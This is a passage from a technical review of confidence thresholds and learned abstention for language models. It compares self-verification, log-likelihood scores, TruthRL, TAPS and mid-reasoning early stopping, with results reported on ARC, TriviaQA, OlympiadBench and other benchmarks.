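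On ARC, self-verification is far better than LL-AVG for these three models. When its error rate was limited to 10%, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 46% of the questions using self-verification, 33% using LL-SUM and less than 1% using LL-AVG. On TruthfulQA, with the same limit, it could answer 12% using LL-SUM and less than 1% using either of the other methods.

Wording also mattered more on TruthfulQA than on ARC. When Phalod presented the check as an audit of an answer, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620. On ARC, the same change made almost no difference to the three models in the table.

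A model that has learned a misconception will probably judge it true when checking its own answer, which may be why self-verification is weaker on TruthfulQA. Phalod suggests something similar but warns that the two tests also differ in other ways. The smallest model, TinyLlama, had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so its "True" was a sign that the answer was wrong. TinyLlama and the fifth model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 28% of ARC questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their poor self-verification on ARC is therefore weak evidence about the method.

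For Phi-2 and the smaller Qwen model on ARC, self-verification has the better AUROC but LL-SUM has the better AURC. Self-verification ranks the answers that LL-AVG picked, while LL-SUM ranks the answers it picked itself. The LL-SUM answers must be right more often, because their AURC is lower despite the worse ranking. Phalod did not test self-verification on the LL-SUM answers, which would be an obvious next step.

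### Thresholds against training a model to abstain

A model can also learn to write "I don't know" itself. Such a model has one fixed coverage, while varying the threshold on a confidence score gives a curve, so the two are awkward to compare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions, then compared their selective risk. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA.

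One of the trained systems, TruthRL, learns by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At matched coverage, it had a lower average risk than a threshold on the original model. Zhang and colleagues split the risk into parts to find out why:

risk at coverage c = r₀/c − A − D · (1 − c)/c

r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. A is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of refused questions that the original model would have answered wrongly.

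On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, r₀ was about 39.8% and coverage was 72.7%. TruthRL had a risk of 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which was computed from ten extra sampled answers. The threshold's refusals were just as well chosen, with a D of 86.8% against 86.2% for TruthRL. The difference in risk comes from A, which was 6.1 points for TruthRL and zero for the threshold, because thresholding doesn't change any answers.

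Over the nine combinations of model and dataset, D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL, 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Asking the model about its answer was much better than using the answer's probability, but worse than comparing several answers.

Because TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, Zhang and colleagues trained the same models only to answer correctly and then applied a threshold, a combination they call TAPS. The table gives average risk, in percent, with confidence scores from a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. R-Tuning teaches a model to say whether it is sure of its answer, and UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

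| Abstention training | Risk of the trained model | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training (TAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

A threshold on the original model beats R-Tuning and UCPO. TAPS has a small lead over TruthRL that depends on one model. Across three settings of the abstention reward, TAPS's risk was 5.1 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3-8B but 0.3 points higher on average for the other two models.

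The clearer advantage of a threshold is that it can reach any coverage without retraining. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues varied TruthRL's reward for abstaining between −0.5 and 0.5, coverage changed by less than five points in eight of the nine cases.

Zhang and colleagues also report AURC for the systems with an adjustable threshold. Accuracy training lowered AURC in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, although the training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama. The probe weakened less because they refitted it after training.

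Learning to abstain may still help. When a probe was applied to the answers TruthRL gave instead of abstaining, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA. Each system was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how well either approach works on unfamiliar questions.

### Stopping partway through the reasoning

A model that reasons step by step may write a long text before reaching a wrong answer. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Davidov, Cohen and colleagues save some of this computation by having the model abstain before it finishes. A small network uses the model's internal activations at every token to estimate the probability that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the model stops generating.

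The rule for stopping partway through an answer is close to Chow's rule applied at every token. Suppose abstaining earns a reward r, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The expected reward for finishing is then the probability that the answer will be right, so the rule stops when that probability is below r. If the probabilities are exact, this never does worse on average than always finishing.

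This rule isn't always the best one, though, because a few more steps can show whether a solution is likely to succeed. Suppose r is 0.3 and a half-written solution has a 25% chance of success. Under the rule, the model stops and earns 0.3. Suppose also that the next few steps will show, with equal probability, that the chance is really 50% or zero. Writing those steps, and then stopping only if the chance is zero, earns an average of 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.40. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal if the underlying model already earns the highest possible reward, but on problems with a right answer, such a model would always find it and never need to abstain.

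They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini on school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. Their main results are selective-generation curves, which plot the accuracy of the finished answers against the abstention rate. The table shows results on OlympiadBench at 90% abstention.

| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Best score before the answer begins | Best score after 100 tokens | Stopping at any token |
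|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Phi-3's 64% accuracy is at 10% coverage, so the system correctly answers only 6.4% of all problems and gives up about 60% of the problems that Phi-3 would have solved. On GSM8K, where both models are right nearly 90% of the time, accuracy rose to 92% when the system abstained on 10% of problems and to 99% when it abstained on 90%.

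One of the weaker baselines asked the model in advance whether it could answer the question correctly. On the mathematics problems, this was often no better than never abstaining. It did better at avoiding toxic text, but it had to abstain 60% of the time to avoid it entirely, compared with 30% for the method that could stop at any token.

Stopping partway necessarily saves fewer tokens than refusing before the model starts. It saved 63–86% as many at 10% abstention and 92–95% as many at 90% abstention. The baselines in these comparisons judge an answer either before it begins or at one early point, so the results don't show that stopping partway selects answers as well as checking the finished solution would.

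### Questions from another source

Davidov and colleagues also trained the small network on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on the other. After training on GSM8K, its results on OlympiadBench closely matched those of a network trained on OlympiadBench. The reverse transfer was slightly worse but still beat every baseline. The two sets differ more in difficulty than in subject.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes of subject in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system, and checked the decisions against five attempts at each problem. Their measure, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning.

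| Training | Mathematics | Science | Python programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Science | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The untrained model tried to solve every programming problem. Training on another subject corrected some of this overconfidence without changing the model's programming ability. The trained model's decisions also followed its own success rate more closely than an unrelated model's, so it had learned more than which problems are hard in general. Macro-F1 describes a single set of decisions, so these results can't be placed on a selective-generation or risk-coverage curve.

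*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports two areas under curves, AURAC and AUGRC. AURAC is the area under accuracy plotted against the abstention rate, which is the same as the area under the selective-generation curve when answers are either right or wrong. The proposed training method, CSR, was best in 22 of 24 comparisons across three models, one familiar question set and three unfamiliar ones. It was therefore best in at least 16 of the 18 comparisons on unfamiliar questions.

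A better ranking doesn't guarantee a useful threshold on new questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared P(True) with a learned selector. The selector was a copy of Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on 8,000 marked answers to TriviaQA questions to judge the original model's answers. For a required confidence τ, they scored a right answer 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. This is Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of 1 − τ, so answering has a positive expected score only if the answer has more than a τ chance of being right.

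Terven and colleagues combined the results for τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85. On TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%, while P(True), recalibrated on held-out questions, answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. Training the model itself to abstain through reinforcement learning did not consistently improve results. When Terven and colleagues applied the selector to another question set, NQ-Open, without refitting it, it still scored better than P(True) but worse than refusing every question. This means that for at least one value of τ, the answers it accepted were right less often than τ required. Salem and colleagues had the opposite problem when they moved a guaranteed threshold from NQ-Open to TriviaQA, where no answers passed.

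Even a perfect confidence score can do little when a model gets almost every input wrong. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests small Qwen2.5 models that pick out names in financial text, and bases confidence on the probabilities of the names they find. On familiar text, keeping the most trusted 40% of sentences reduced the share containing an error from 34.3% to below 2%. On moderately different text, the share fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% at low coverage. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and AURC was 0.92 to 0.95. A random ranking would have an AURC of 0.95, and a perfect one could only lower it to 0.80.
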